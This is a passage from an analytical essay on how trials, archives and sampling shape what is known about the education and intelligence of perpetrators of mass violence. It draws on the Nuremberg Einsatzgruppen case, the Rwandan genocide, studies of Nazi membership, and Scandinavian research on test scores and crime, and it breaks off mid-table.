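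Gambetta and Hertog compared violent Islamists with several other groups and found that graduates in science, engineering and medicine were all common in Islamist movements, but only engineers were strongly overrepresented among the graduates in *violent* groups. General political engagement can't easily explain this, since doctors were engaged too. Leaders may have recruited engineers for bomb-making skills, or the explanation may lie in the kind of people who choose to study engineering. In either case, the finding concerns the subject graduates studied rather than their ability.

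Recruitment to the Islamic State gives a better view of who joins before much screening has taken place. Cerina, Barrie and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism*, used leaked border forms on 1,051 recruits from nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They compared these recruits with 5,093 Muslim men surveyed in the same countries, mostly before the recruits left. Their statistical model allows for the possibility that a few of the surveyed men joined later.

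A college education had a small effect. Among unmarried 26-year-old men who were not students and had relatively high-status occupations, the model predicts that 28 in 100,000 would join if they had been to college and 23 in 100,000 if they had not. That is a ratio of 1.2, compared with the tenfold difference in Berrebi's data. There is about a 7% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The effect was larger in Egypt and Tunisia, the two countries that Cerina and colleagues analysed separately, though the Egyptian estimate is based on only 66 recruits.

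Nationality mattered far more than schooling. Among the people studied, about 200 in every 100,000 Tunisians joined, compared with 4 in every 100,000 Egyptians, a fiftyfold difference. Even a man with every characteristic that favoured joining was extremely unlikely to join.

Men who were unemployed or did manual or farm work were clearly less likely to join than other men. This fits poorly with Bueno De Mesquita's account of volunteers, because these men had the least to give up. In Egypt, college education raised the chance of joining more among these low-status men than among others, as it might if graduates resented having no suitable work. In Tunisia, it raised the chance more among the other men.

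Country-level evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment*, Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues also used the Islamic State's personnel records, and found that countries with higher unemployment tended to produce more recruits. The strength of this relationship varied by place, and they think travel costs are the most plausible reason. Travel costs could also reconcile the two studies. High unemployment may have made more men want to leave, including men who still had jobs but expected little from them, while the poorest could not pay for the journey to Syria. If so, the Islamic State's border forms would overrepresent men with money even before commanders chose among them.

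## How trials, archives and authors choose which perpetrators are known

The record term in the odds formula depends on whose names courts, archives and authors preserve. For Nazi Germany, one trial has greatly influenced it. In 1947 and 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing units in the Soviet Union. The historian Hilary Earl argues that this trial has had a lasting influence on how scholars understand Nazi perpetrators, and the Central European History Society's *2009 Hans Rosenberg Book Prize Laudatio* (2025) finds her argument persuasive.

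### Twenty-four seats in the dock

The trial almost didn't take place. American investigators had found the units' own reports of their killings, and a young lawyer named Benjamin Ferencz wanted to prosecute the men responsible. According to Consider the Source New York's *Benjamin Ferencz Case Study*, Telford Taylor, who ran the American prosecutions, told Ferencz there wasn't enough money. Ferencz offered to handle the case himself, and Taylor made him chief prosecutor.

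About 3,000 men had served in the units. Ferencz, in *Preparing for Trial*, describes how he got from there to 24 defendants:

- The Allies had to be holding the man already, and he had to be fit to stand trial. SS leaders who were in the Nuremberg jail as possible witnesses had priority.
- His name had to appear prominently in the captured documents.
- Ferencz, a former sergeant, decided to prosecute no enlisted men, because he believed that responsibility starts at the top.
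- Among the officers, he wanted those with the highest rank and "the most educated killers we could lay our hands on".
- No trial could have more than 24 defendants, because the dock had 24 seats.

Ferencz admits that some of this may look slightly stupid and says a lottery might have been almost as good. A lottery would have given a much better estimate of how educated the killers were.

The rule about enlisted men had at least one exception. In *From Weimar to Nuremberg*, a thesis based on the trial transcript, James Taylor (2006) identifies the defendant Mathias Graf as a master sergeant. But most of the defendants were senior. Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 9* lists 17 of the 24 as having commanded one of the four Einsatzgruppen or one of the smaller detachments.

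It is hard to tell how much Ferencz's preference for educated men added to this. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*, reports that a plan from March 1947 listed 27 suspects for the case, so the shortage of seats could have removed only a few of them. The list kept changing, and prosecutors added six of the eventual defendants, including the opera singer Waldemar Klingelhöfer, between the first indictment on 3 July and the end of that month. Still, most of the narrowing must have happened before March, when rank, captivity and the surviving documents reduced 3,000 men to a few dozen. A group selected that way probably already included many graduates.

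Some of the most important suspects also died before they could be tried. Franz Walter Stahlecker and Arthur Nebe, the first commanders of Einsatzgruppen A and B, did not survive the war, so their successors stood trial.

### What the defendants' degrees can show

Only 22 of the 24 defendants stood trial to the end. Emil Haussmann killed himself after receiving the indictment. The tribunal dropped the case against Otto Rasch because he had advanced Parkinson's disease. Rasch had two doctorates, and Ferencz holds him responsible for the massacre at Babi Yar, where a unit under his command reported killing 33,771 Jews in two days.

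Of the remaining 22, James Taylor counts 18 with the German equivalent of a bachelor's degree, six of whom also had a graduate degree. Before their careers in the SS, most had been civil servants, lawyers or businessmen. There were also a pastor, the opera singer and a university professor, Franz Six. In her doctoral dissertation on the trial, Earl (2002) likewise found that the defendants were similar in age and education.

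Of the 22 defendants, 18 (82%) were graduates, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share among all Einsatzgruppen officers. The units had about 480 officers at any one time. If the 18 were the only graduates among them, the share was 4%. If the other four defendants were the only officers without degrees, it was 99%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the trial evidence alone doesn't rule out anything in between. If Ferencz had drawn 22 officers at random and found 18 graduates, we could be fairly confident that the true share was between 60% and 95%.

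Rank alone might account for the figure. Suppose 120 of the 480 officers, or 25%, had degrees, but these graduates held 32 of the 40 commands. A prosecutor who picked 22 commanders without considering their education would, on average, pick about 18 graduates.

Ferencz may also have had a legal reason to prefer educated defendants. Many of the men argued that they had only followed orders. In a popular history for Warfare History Network, Jones writes that the judges counted the defendants' education and social standing against this defence. A lawyer would presumably have found it harder than a labourer to persuade a court that he hadn't known the orders were criminal. If Ferencz anticipated this, he had good reason to charge educated men and to mention their degrees in court, although the only reason he gives for his choice is that responsibility starts at the top.

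### A case for each part of the elite

The Einsatzgruppen case was the ninth of twelve trials the Americans held at Nuremberg after the international trial of Hermann Göring and other Nazi leaders. Heller describes how Telford Taylor's office chose the defendants. The Americans were holding nearly 100,000 suspected war criminals in their zone of Germany. A working group studied the country's political, military, economic and social organisation to find the most responsible people in each field. By August 1946 it had identified about 2,500 (Taylor later put the figure at almost 5,000). Taylor hoped to try 200 to 400 of them in 36 trials, but time and money ran short, and his office indicted 185.

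It grouped them mainly by occupation:

| Defendants | Cases | Number indicted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and jurists | Medical, Justice | 39 |
| SS officials and officers | Pohl, RuSHA, Einsatzgruppen | 56 |
| Industrialists | Flick, Farben, Krupp | 42 |
| Military commanders | Milch, Hostage, High Command | 27 |
| Government officials | Ministries | 21 |

Doctors, judges and prosecutors had degrees, as did most senior German officials, because of the civil service's entry rules. By trying people from these groups, the programme guaranteed a well-educated set of defendants before anyone had looked at an individual file, regardless of who did most of the killing.

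Earl writes in *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* that Telford Taylor wanted representative samples from the worst-offending Nazi groups. Taylor wanted examples of each group, not a statistically representative sample, which would contain each group in proportion to its size. Examples are a sensible way to show how widely responsibility was spread, but they don't show how much of it belonged to doctors and how much to policemen.

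Heller adds that the prosecution staff wanted to dispel the illusion that the Third Reich had been the tyranny of Hitler and a few henchmen by showing that respectable Germans had taken part. A writer who cites the Nuremberg defendants as evidence that the German elite was deeply involved is right about the defendants, or at least the 142 whom the tribunals convicted. But the high proportion of elite defendants reflects what the prosecutors wanted to prove.

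Other courts dealt with less prominent suspects. Telford Taylor (1949) recounts in *Final Report on the Nuernberg War Crimes Trials* that in June 1945 the Allied military chiefs allowed their commanders to start trying war criminals, except those who had held high political, civil or military positions. The US Army then prosecuted many people for atrocities in the concentration camps and for crimes against Americans. The senior suspects went to Nuremberg, where the trials most people have heard of took place. This sorting by position probably made the best-known defendants better educated than war criminals as a whole, even if prosecutors didn't select for education.

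Courtroom size also affected who was tried in other cases. The smaller courtrooms had space for 14 defendants, and the High Command case started with 25 suspects but went ahead with 14. According to an internal memo, General Johannes Friessner, who had commanded two army groups, was left out because the dock was full.

### Studies that reach the lower ranks

In *Ordinary Men* (2024; first published in 1992), Christopher Browning studied a very different group of killers, the middle-aged policemen of Reserve Police Battalion 101, who shot Jews in occupied Poland. A Penn State textbook explains that Browning relied on a postwar criminal investigation of these men, who came from Hamburg. His sample covered 210 of the roughly 500 who served in 1942. Most were working class, so very few can have had degrees.

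Browning estimates that perhaps 10%, and certainly no more than 20%, of Battalion 101 did not become killers. At least 80% of a unit with hardly any graduates therefore took part in mass murder. This shows how much the answer to "who were the killers?" depends on whose files a historian reads, since someone who knew only Battalion 101 would think of them as dockers and drivers rather than lawyers. The battalion had too few graduates to show whether they would have behaved any better or worse than the other men.

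Browning did not choose the battalion at random either. In *Ordinary Men*, an interview on the Psychiatry & Psychotherapy Podcast, he says he recognised a test case when he read that the commander had let his men decline to take part, because the offer made their behaviour informative. If such offers were rare, the battalion may not be typical of police units, though it is hard to see why this would affect how educated its members were.

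The testimony is also biased. The men were tried in 1967 and 1968, a quarter of a century after the shootings. James Taylor points out that West German law required prosecutors in a murder case to prove intent, so defendants had reason to deny that they had hated Jews. This distorts the evidence about motives much more than the evidence about occupations.

Armelin (2024), in *The social dynamics of genocide*, used similar interrogations to study Einsatzkommando 12, a detachment of Einsatzgruppe D. The detachment began with 80 to 100 men from the SD, the Gestapo and the criminal police. A platoon of the Order Police (Germany's uniformed police) and some soldiers of the Waffen-SS (the armed branch of the SS) reinforced them. The SD men tended to be younger and better educated than the members of the Gestapo, the criminal police and the Order Police, who usually had only professional training.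 Armelin compared when the men joined the party or the Hitler Youth and found no sign that any of these groups was clearly more fanatical than the others.

Men from every group shot people, but the groups otherwise largely did separate work and kept to themselves. SD men gathered information, wrote reports and set the unit's objectives, while the Gestapo and criminal police did administrative work and interrogated suspects. The Order Police and Waffen-SS often guarded roads and carried out shootings. In the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv, however, the Order Police secured the site, Gestapo and criminal police officers did the shooting, and SD men gave the orders.

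Nuremberg prosecutors also charged two men from Einsatzkommando 12, its commander Gustav Nosske and Haussmann, the officer who killed himself. The unit therefore appears in the Nuremberg record through two officers. The West German interrogations of the 1950s to 1970s add the policemen who rode behind them in a truck.

Armelin's study describes how the groups related to one another, but doesn't estimate what share of the unit had degrees. The witnesses were the men whom investigators managed to find and question, and they had reasons to lie. German law treated accomplices more leniently than murderers, so a policeman helped his own case by saying he had only followed the SD's orders. Such statements may exaggerate how far the educated men were in charge. But former members of several groups described the same hierarchy, so the policemen are unlikely to have invented it.

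### Fifteen hundred biographies

The sociologist Michael Mann tried to cover perpetrators of every rank in *Were the Perpetrators of Genocide "Ordinary Men" or "Real Nazis"?*, which analyses the biographies of 1,581 men and women involved in Nazi genocide, the largest such sample at the time. About a tenth of them were women, Sudeten Germans, or ethnic Germans from other countries who joined after the German army arrived, and most of this group seemed fairly ordinary. Of the remaining 1,420 or so, two thirds were long-term Nazis and one third had been extremists before the war. Many had made a career of violence. Mann concludes that the perpetrators were closer to "real Nazis" than to ordinary Germans.

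He also found that they came disproportionately from the groups in which the Nazi movement was strongest, and that the more committed Nazis had higher ranks. In much of the German state, senior men were also more educated. A court that tries senior men, as the one at Nuremberg did, will therefore find many educated fanatics, even if graduates in the country as a whole were no more fanatical than anyone else.

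Two biases could affect Mann's result in opposite directions. In a later book chapter, *Nazis, II*, Mann (2012) warns that what we know about individual perpetrators relies heavily on their testimony in postwar trials. They said they had been afraid, disciplined, or small cogs in a machine. Nobody admitted to enjoying the killing, and few wanted to talk about their achievements in the SS. Such testimony makes the perpetrators look less ideological than they were.

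On the other hand, investigators probably found it easier to identify a man who had belonged to the SS for ten years than a reservist or a local helper. If so, long-term Nazis are more common in the biographies than they were among the killers. Mann's main finding is fairly safe from the first bias, because party and SS files can confirm when a man joined. The second bias is harder to rule out, because a person without a file doesn't appear in the sample.

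He and Browning could both be right about the people they studied, because their samples were so different. Browning's was a battalion of middle-aged reservists, which could easily have been less ideological than most of the organisations that took part.

### Who leaves a trace

Ferencz took his evidence, and to a large extent his choice of defendants, from documents. In Einsatzkommando 12, the SD men drafted the reports to Berlin, and they were also the better-educated members. They had less reason to name a policeman who guarded the road to an execution site. Educated men were therefore probably easier to identify from the files than others who had killed as many people, though nobody has shown this by comparing the names in the reports with a full list of members. Such a comparison may be possible for Einsatzkommando 12, because West German investigators had compiled a list of its known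 members by 1963.

People who write well probably leave more letters, diaries and memoirs, though this is only a guess about perpetrators. Armelin had no personal papers from members of Einsatzkommando 12 to work with, so the educated men in that unit left historians no more to use than the others did.

Access to archives can change which perpetrators historians know about. Historians used to think that the 3,000 men of the Einsatzgruppen had killed their million victims alone. Earl explains that later research uncovered thousands of reinforcements from the Order Police, the Waffen-SS and the regular army. When archives in the former Soviet Union opened, historians also began to study the local auxiliary police. For decades, historians had blamed the Einsatzgruppen, many of whose leaders had doctorates, for murders that many less educated men from other units had helped to commit.

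PBS's *Worse Than War*, an extract from a book by Daniel Goldhagen, says that almost nobody researched perpetrators for the first few decades, and that people wrongly believed they were few and mainly SS men. With so little research on anyone else, the men from the famous trials easily became the standard examples.

Investigators gave some institutions very little attention from the start. In September 1946 Ferencz complained to Telford Taylor that none of the analysts in Berlin were gathering evidence against the Gestapo or against officials in the ministries of propaganda, education and finance. He thought they deserved prosecution at least as much as some of the people his colleagues were pursuing. No lawyer in Nuremberg had taken on those cases, so nobody had asked the analysts for evidence. Many of the neglected officials would have been graduates, so here the gaps in the investigation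 may have hidden educated perpetrators.

Whole regimes can escape investigation too. After Germany lost the war, its enemies occupied the country, seized its files and put its leaders on trial. No foreign army captured the headquarters of Stalin's NKVD, and many NKVD recruits had only been to primary school. If the Soviet Union had been the defeated power, the standard example of a perpetrator might be a barely literate interrogator. This is speculation. Testing whether the investigated regimes had unusually educated killers would require a list of regimes that includes those whose archives are still closed.

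The evidence is slightly better for terrorism, where attackers who fail may drop out of the record. Benmelech and Berrebi found that better-educated Palestinian suicide bombers were less likely to fail. If 100 educated men and 100 others attempted attacks, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second failed, a list of successful attackers would have 90 educated men and 70 others. The educated share would be 56% instead of 50%, which is a small distortion. Plots that collapse before anyone notices them could add to it, but they can't be counted.

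### Why authors choose the cultured killer

Klingelhöfer, a trained opera singer, was one of 24 defendants and one of about 3,000 men in the Einsatzgruppen, but popular accounts keep mentioning him. Jones mentions him along with lawyers and university lecturers. DW opens its article on Scharpf and Gläßel with him, although their main evidence is about Argentine officers with poor marks, and then lists professors, art historians, dentists and a pastor among the leaders of the killing units. These details are accurate, and it is understandable that an editor would choose a singer over a police clerk. But a reader who has met the same singer in several articles may think there were many like him.

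Writers probably single out graduates because a murderer with a doctorate is surprising and seems to need an explanation in a way that one with a criminal record doesn't. However, two articles are not much evidence of a general habit. A fairer test would compare how often later books mention each of the 22 defendants, graduates and others, allowing for differences in rank and number of victims.

Authors seem to want a perpetrator who upsets some expectation, and being educated is only one way to do that. Browning's reservists became famous because they were so ordinary. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, had no degree but is better known than nearly all of the RSHA's lawyers. Hannah Arendt's book about his trial made him the classic example of a dull bureaucrat, though James Taylor notes that most scholars now think she believed too much of what he said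 in court.

### Educated perpetrators who escaped

Some selection effects lower the count of educated perpetrators. Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, is the best-known example of a graduate who never stood trial. Heller cites a historian who attributes Mengele's absence from the Medical case partly to the amount of evidence the prosecutors had to handle. The three lawyers who should have been the main defendants in the Justice case died before the trial began. Statistics on the Nuremberg defendants omit these men, but any history of Nazi medicine or law will include them.

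Powerful friends helped some perpetrators avoid indictment. Karl Wolff, who had been Himmler's chief of staff, negotiated secretly with the Allies over the surrender of German forces in Italy. The American intelligence officer Allen Dulles promised to protect him, and the prosecutor Telford Taylor, who had expected to indict him, never did. Such protection depended on rank and usefulness, so a degree would have helped only to the extent that it had helped a man rise.

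Senior men could also claim ignorance, which someone whom witnesses had seen with a gun could not. Field Marshal Erhard Milch had signed letters authorising medical experiments on prisoners at Dachau, but said he had never read them. An American analyst warned that the court could not simply dismiss this, because executives often sign letters their subordinates have written. The prosecutors removed Milch from the Medical case and tried him separately. If many educated perpetrators worked at desks, courts may have convicted fewer of them than their part in the killing deserved.

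A conviction did not always end a man's career. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #9, The Einsatzgruppen Case* records that the Americans hanged only four of the 14 men sentenced to death. Another of the 14 died in Belgian custody, and all the remaining convicts were free by 1958. Klingelhöfer was paroled in 1956 and took an office job in a small town in the Black Forest. Most of the RSHA's leaders also went back to ordinary work.

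Historians can count the educated perpetrators they have identified, whatever those men did later. The count is too low only if other educated men hid their past so well that nobody ever connected them with the crimes. A doctor or lawyer who needed his old certificates to work could not easily change his name, while a labourer could start again without any papers. But an educated man may have been better at inventing a respectable wartime career. It isn't clear which effect mattered more.

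## Participation rates in whole populations

Counting the people who took no part avoids most of the problems with trials and archives. It requires data on a whole population or a fair sample of one. For mass violence, the best such data come from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority seized power in April 1994 and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary villagers killed at least half a million people.

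Rwanda's government later tried suspects in the 1994 genocide in local courts called gacaca. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matches the records of about 1.6 million trials and estimates that between 847,233 and 888,307 people took part. Nearly three quarters were guilty only of property crimes such as looting, and about 230,000 of at least one violent offence. Other estimates of the number of violent participants range from under 200,000 to more than 400,000. *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom, 2013) estimates that about one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence. In Tare, a rural community that McDoom mapped house by house, 188 of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over (22%) took part.

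With rates this high, a survey of a few hundred households will include dozens of perpetrators, whereas a survey of that size would be useless for studying terrorists. The organisers also did very little screening. *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide* (Friedman, 2013) points out that radio broadcasts invited everyone to join and that the killers mostly used farm tools. The participants' schooling therefore depends much less on the leaders' preferences than it does in an underground movement.

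### Schooling and participation in Rwanda

The most direct evidence comes from a survey that began before the genocide. Between 1989 and 1992, researchers interviewed 1,248 farming households about their land, income and education. For *An Economic Profile of Peasant Perpetrators of Genocide* (2003), Verwimp set out in 2000 to trace 352 of these households and learned what had happened to nearly all their members. Local assistants asked families, neighbours and officials what each person had done, and classed people in categories such as perpetrator, thief and protector of Tutsi. Because the households were sampled before the genocide, they could not have been chosen for their part in the killing.

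Of the 461 Hutu men and boys over 12, 59 were perpetrators, a participation rate of 12.8%. Verwimp knew the schooling of all but 26 of the 461:

| Schooling | Number | Perpetrators | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 21 | 13% |
| Some primary | 208 | 22 | 11% |
| Completed primary | 57 | 10 | 18% |
| Beyond primary | 14 | 5 | 36% |

Among men who had at least finished primary school, 21% took part, compared with 12% of those who had not. A gap that size would seldom arise by chance, but it depends on only 15 educated perpetrators. The 36% rate is even less certain because it comes from five perpetrators among 14 men, so the true rate could be anything from about 13% to 65%.

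Verwimp also ran a regression that adjusts for age, household income, land and other characteristics. In it, literate men had 0.78 times the odds of being perpetrators, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.5, so literacy could have cut the odds by more than half or raised them by half. Literacy is also a lower standard than finishing primary school, and adjusting for income may hide some of the effect of education, because educated people tend to earn more.

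Work predicted participation better than schooling did. The rate was 8% among men who worked only on the family farm, 20% among those who also worked on other people's farms, and 28% among those with jobs outside agriculture. Verwimp notes that secure, well-paid jobs depended on political loyalty, so education may have raised participation by getting men jobs that tied them to the regime, without changing what they valued. Participation was highest at the two ends of rural society. At least one perpetrator came from 28% of landlord and employer households and 23% of households with almost no land, compared with 13% of middling farmers' households. He suggests that landlords had property and privileges to defend, while the nearly landless hoped to gain fields and were too vulnerable to refuse.

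The original survey left out households with no land, and many accounts describe landless young men as the core of the militias. If those men had little schooling and often took part, the true gap in participation between educated and uneducated men was smaller than in the table. Neighbours may also have remembered a prominent man's crimes better than a labourer's, which would exaggerate the gap.

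### Educated districts and educated people

Friedman compared 145 communes, districts with about 45,000 Hutu residents on average. She estimated participation by dividing the number of people accused in the gacaca courts by the Hutu population, and took schooling and employment from the 1991 census. The average participation rate was 14%. It was 2.5 percentage points higher where average Hutu schooling was one standard deviation higher, and 4 points lower where formal employment was one standard deviation higher. The schooling of people without formal jobs seemed to matter most, which fits the theory that education causes anger when it doesn't lead to work.

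In *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, Nyseth Brehm studied the level of killing in 142 communes. Wahutu reports in *Why Ordinary People Kill* that Nyseth Brehm, too, found that violence was often worse where more people were educated.

These are findings about places, and they may not hold for the people who lived there. Imagine two communes with 1,000 Hutu men each:

| | Educated men who took part | Other men who took part | Overall rate |
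|---|---|---|---|
| Commune A | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 9.5% |
| Commune B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 17% |

Commune B has more educated men and more participation, although in both communes educated men are half as likely as others to take part. Perhaps commune B is near a town with good schools and an active branch of an extremist party. Friedman warns that her results don't imply that the most educated people within an area are the most likely to fight.

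The Rwandan data on employment may contain a reversal of this kind. Verwimp found that men with jobs off the farm were more likely to take part, while Friedman found that communes with more formal employment had less participation. Both findings can be right, because a healthy labour market could give everyone in a district something to lose even if the men who held the jobs were under the most pressure to show loyalty. The two studies also cover different areas and define employment differently. On schooling, the individual and district results agree in direction.

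Accusations are also an imperfect measure of guilt. Friedman thinks communes with few survivors probably had too few accusations, because the witnesses were dead.

### Organisers and ordinary participants

*How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus 2004) draws on interviews with 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, most of whom Straus picked at random from prison lists. McDoom reports that Straus later concluded the killers were "ordinary in all but the crimes they committed". But Straus expected his sample to miss the worst killers. Some had died or were still fighting in Congo, others were awaiting trial before the international tribunal in Tanzania, and the prisoners who confessed tended not to be the most committed killers. His sample therefore had too few leaders to represent the perpetrators as a whole, the opposite of the problem with the Nuremberg defendants.

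The organisers of the violence differed from the people they led. Interviews in Tare with 37 convicted men and 79 others showed no clear relationship between years of schooling and participation. But of the seven people residents named as especially influential in drawing others in, six were better educated and wealthier than the average participant. The seventh was a former soldier who acted as a bodyguard to their leader. The leader headed the local branch of a political party, had been a police commissioner and had a salaried job with an international organisation.

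The participation rates show no sign that schooling made Rwandans much less willing to take part, though an effect that large should be visible in them. The rates are more compatible with schooling making little difference to most men and giving a few of them the standing to organise the rest.

### Nazi membership in the professions

Historians can compare membership of Nazi organisations with the size of each German profession. Michael Kater's *Doctors under Hitler* (1989) does this for doctors and finds that about 45% joined the Nazi Party and about 7% joined the SS.

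Because most doctors were men, their 7% SS membership rate is better compared with the rate among adult men than with the rate in the general population, which includes women and children. Less than 1% of the general population belonged to the SS, so writers often conclude that doctors were at least seven times as likely to join. But if adult men were about a third of the population, a rate just under 1% for everyone could mean almost 3% for adult men, which would make doctors a little over twice as likely to join. The same correction applies to party membership. The party had about eight million members by the end of the war, most of them men, so perhaps a quarter of adult men belonged, compared with 45% of doctors.

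Even a twofold difference counts against the idea that educated people avoided the movement. But doctors had particular reasons to join, because the regime's racial programmes gave them work and influence, and the expulsion of Jewish colleagues left practices and hospital posts to fill. Schoolteachers, many of whom were also graduates, joined the SS much less often, which suggests that people's profession affected whether they joined more than having a degree did.

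Ziegler (1990), in *Nazi Germany's New Aristocracy*, analysed the personnel files of SS officers from 1925 to 1939 and found university graduates alongside former gardeners, mechanics and office clerks. Graduates can still be overrepresented in a socially mixed officer corps. They were only about 2% of German men, so if they made up 10% of the officers, they would be overrepresented fivefold.

Party membership is a weak measure of participation in atrocities, because most members never killed anyone and some joined to protect their careers. Participation rates for the crimes themselves would be far lower. About 147 of the RSHA leaders Wildt studied were graduates, or about one for every 2,400 of the 350,000 people in the German professions. Many other professionals took part elsewhere, but nobody has counted them all, so the rate for the professions as a whole is unknown.

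### Test scores and violent crime

The Rwandan and German data do not measure ability. The best data on ability come from Sweden and Finland, where military conscription meant that most young men took the same intelligence test. Researchers can link the scores to national crime registers and so include the men who never committed a crime.

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Thomas Frisell and colleagues, 2012) covers 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Men with higher cognitive ability scores at 18 were less likely to have a conviction for violent crime. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern among 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, with some departures from a straight line at the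 top and bottom of the range, so the relationship is not due only to a few men with very low scores.

However, low scores might not be the cause, since a poor or violent home could both hold back a boy's learning and make him more likely to commit crimes. Adjusting for the family's income and social position barely changed the Swedish result, but these measures miss much about a family. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers. If the association came entirely from the family, brothers with different scores would be equally likely to have a conviction.

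| Comparison | Strength of association |
|---|---|
| All men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

These figures are coefficients from a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Zero means no association, and a negative figure means that men with higher scores have fewer convictions. The association weakens as the brothers share more of their upbringing and genes, and among full brothers it is a little over half as strong as in the population. Part of this weakening could be an artefact, because random errors in test scores matter more when researchers compare brothers, whose true scores tend to be close. Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors could not explain all of it, so some of the association probably comes from families.

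The rest need not be an effect of ability. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and they can have different friends, illnesses and head injuries. Attention problems, for example, could both lower one brother's score and make him more likely to get into fights.

### Offenders who avoid conviction

A crime register records convictions, so a clever offender who never gets caught counts as innocent. Suppose 8% of low-scoring men and 2% of high-scoring men have convictions. If the courts convict 40% of offenders in the low-scoring group but only 10% in the high-scoring group, then 20% of both groups are offenders, and the whole difference in conviction rates comes from detection.

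Researchers can test whether more intelligent offenders escape detection by asking people what offences they have committed. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared New Zealand adolescents who had police records with others who reported similar offences but had escaped police attention. The two groups had similar intelligence scores, and both scored lower than adolescents who reported little delinquency. If more intelligent offenders had been escaping detection, the group without police records should have scored higher than the group with them.

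That result covers teenagers and common offences. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, bribery or the abuse of an official position, where skill at planning and concealment is more useful and survey respondents risk more by answering honestly. Differences in detection can't easily explain the relationship between test scores and violence, but that relationship may not extend to these other crimes.

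### Whether schooling itself reduces crime

People who stay in school may already differ from those who leave early. To separate the effect of schooling from these differences, economists use laws that forced some children to stay longer. Pupils born just too early to be covered could still leave at the old minimum age, while similar pupils born slightly later had to stay on. If the later group commits less crime and nothing else changed at the same time, the extra schooling is probably the reason.

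In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used changes in American school-leaving laws to estimate that an extra year of schooling lowered a white man's chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points and a black man's by nearly 0.4 points. Men with more schooling also reported committing fewer offences in surveys, which suggests that schooling changed behaviour and did not simply help offenders avoid arrest.

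In *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (2015), Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist studied a Swedish reform that lengthened compulsory schooling. For men, an extra year of schooling reduced the likelihood of a conviction by 6.7% and of imprisonment by 15.5%. They found no evidence of an effect on women.

Such studies measure the effect of an extra year of school on 15-year-olds who would otherwise have left, so we can't infer from them what a doctorate in law does to a man of 25. They also don't show that schooling improved anyone's values. Schooling could reduce crime by raising wages, by keeping boys off the streets or by teaching them to think further ahead. A man who refrains from robbery because he has a good job to lose may care no more about the victim than he did before.

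This helps explain why schooling is associated with less crime in Sweden but not with less participation in the violence in Rwanda. In a country at peace, a man can lose his job for assaulting a neighbour. In Rwanda in 1994, the authorities demanded violence, and a man whose job depended on political loyalty could lose it by refusing. If education mainly gives people more to lose, it will discourage violence that the state punishes and may encourage violence that it rewards.

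### Intelligence and dark traits

Personality research comes closer to measuring values than crime statistics do. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for narcissism (self-importance and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness, often combined with impulsive behaviour). Two rival theories predict a link between these traits and intelligence. On the "evil genius" theory, clever people exploit others more because they are better at it. On the compensation theory, less able people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by other means.

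*A meta-analysis of the Dark Triad and intelligence* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found little support for either theory, since the average correlations between the traits and intelligence were close to zero. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Moritz Michels, 2022) drew on a larger body of research and found that intelligence had no overall relationship with narcissism or Machiavellianism and a small negative one with psychopathy.

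*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, and conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) reports that intelligence had a correlation of −0.07 with psychopathy and −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on a long record of harmful behaviour. Among the components of psychopathy, emotional coldness was associated with slightly lower intelligence, but the interpersonal component, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, was associated with slightly higher intelligence.

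A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If IQ and psychopathic traits both follow bell curves, about 1.4% of people with an IQ of 130 would be among the 2% of the population with the most psychopathic traits, compared with about 2.7% of people with an IQ of 70. A city with 10,000 residents with an IQ of 130 would still have about 140 of them in that group.

Most of these studies use questionnaires, and an intelligent person with dark traits may see which answers to avoid. Many also use students, whose narrow range of ability usually makes correlations look weaker. The true correlations could therefore be somewhat larger in either direction, although nothing in the data suggests a strong relationship.

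It is also unclear how closely dark traits are related to mass violence. Most RSHA leaders returned to ordinary careers after the war, and people with severe psychopathic traits often struggle to sustain such careers. A person can also take part in atrocities out of ideological conviction, obedience or ambition while scoring normally on every scale of dark traits. If this was true of most organisers, intelligence could be related to either dark traits or organised killing without being related to the other.

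### How often people do harm and how much harm they do

Crime registers count people, and a man who breaks someone's jaw in a bar counts as one violent offender. An official who organises the deportation of a town might not appear at all. Ability can affect both how often people do serious harm and how much harm each of them can do, and it can raise one while lowering the other.

In an invented country of 100,000 men, 10,000 are very able. 1% of the very able are willing to kill, compared with 3% of the others. But one in 20 of the very able reaches a senior post, compared with one in 900 of the others, and willingness to kill does not affect promotion. A willing man causes 1,000 deaths if he holds a senior post and one if he does not.

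| | Very able men | Other men |
|---|---|---|
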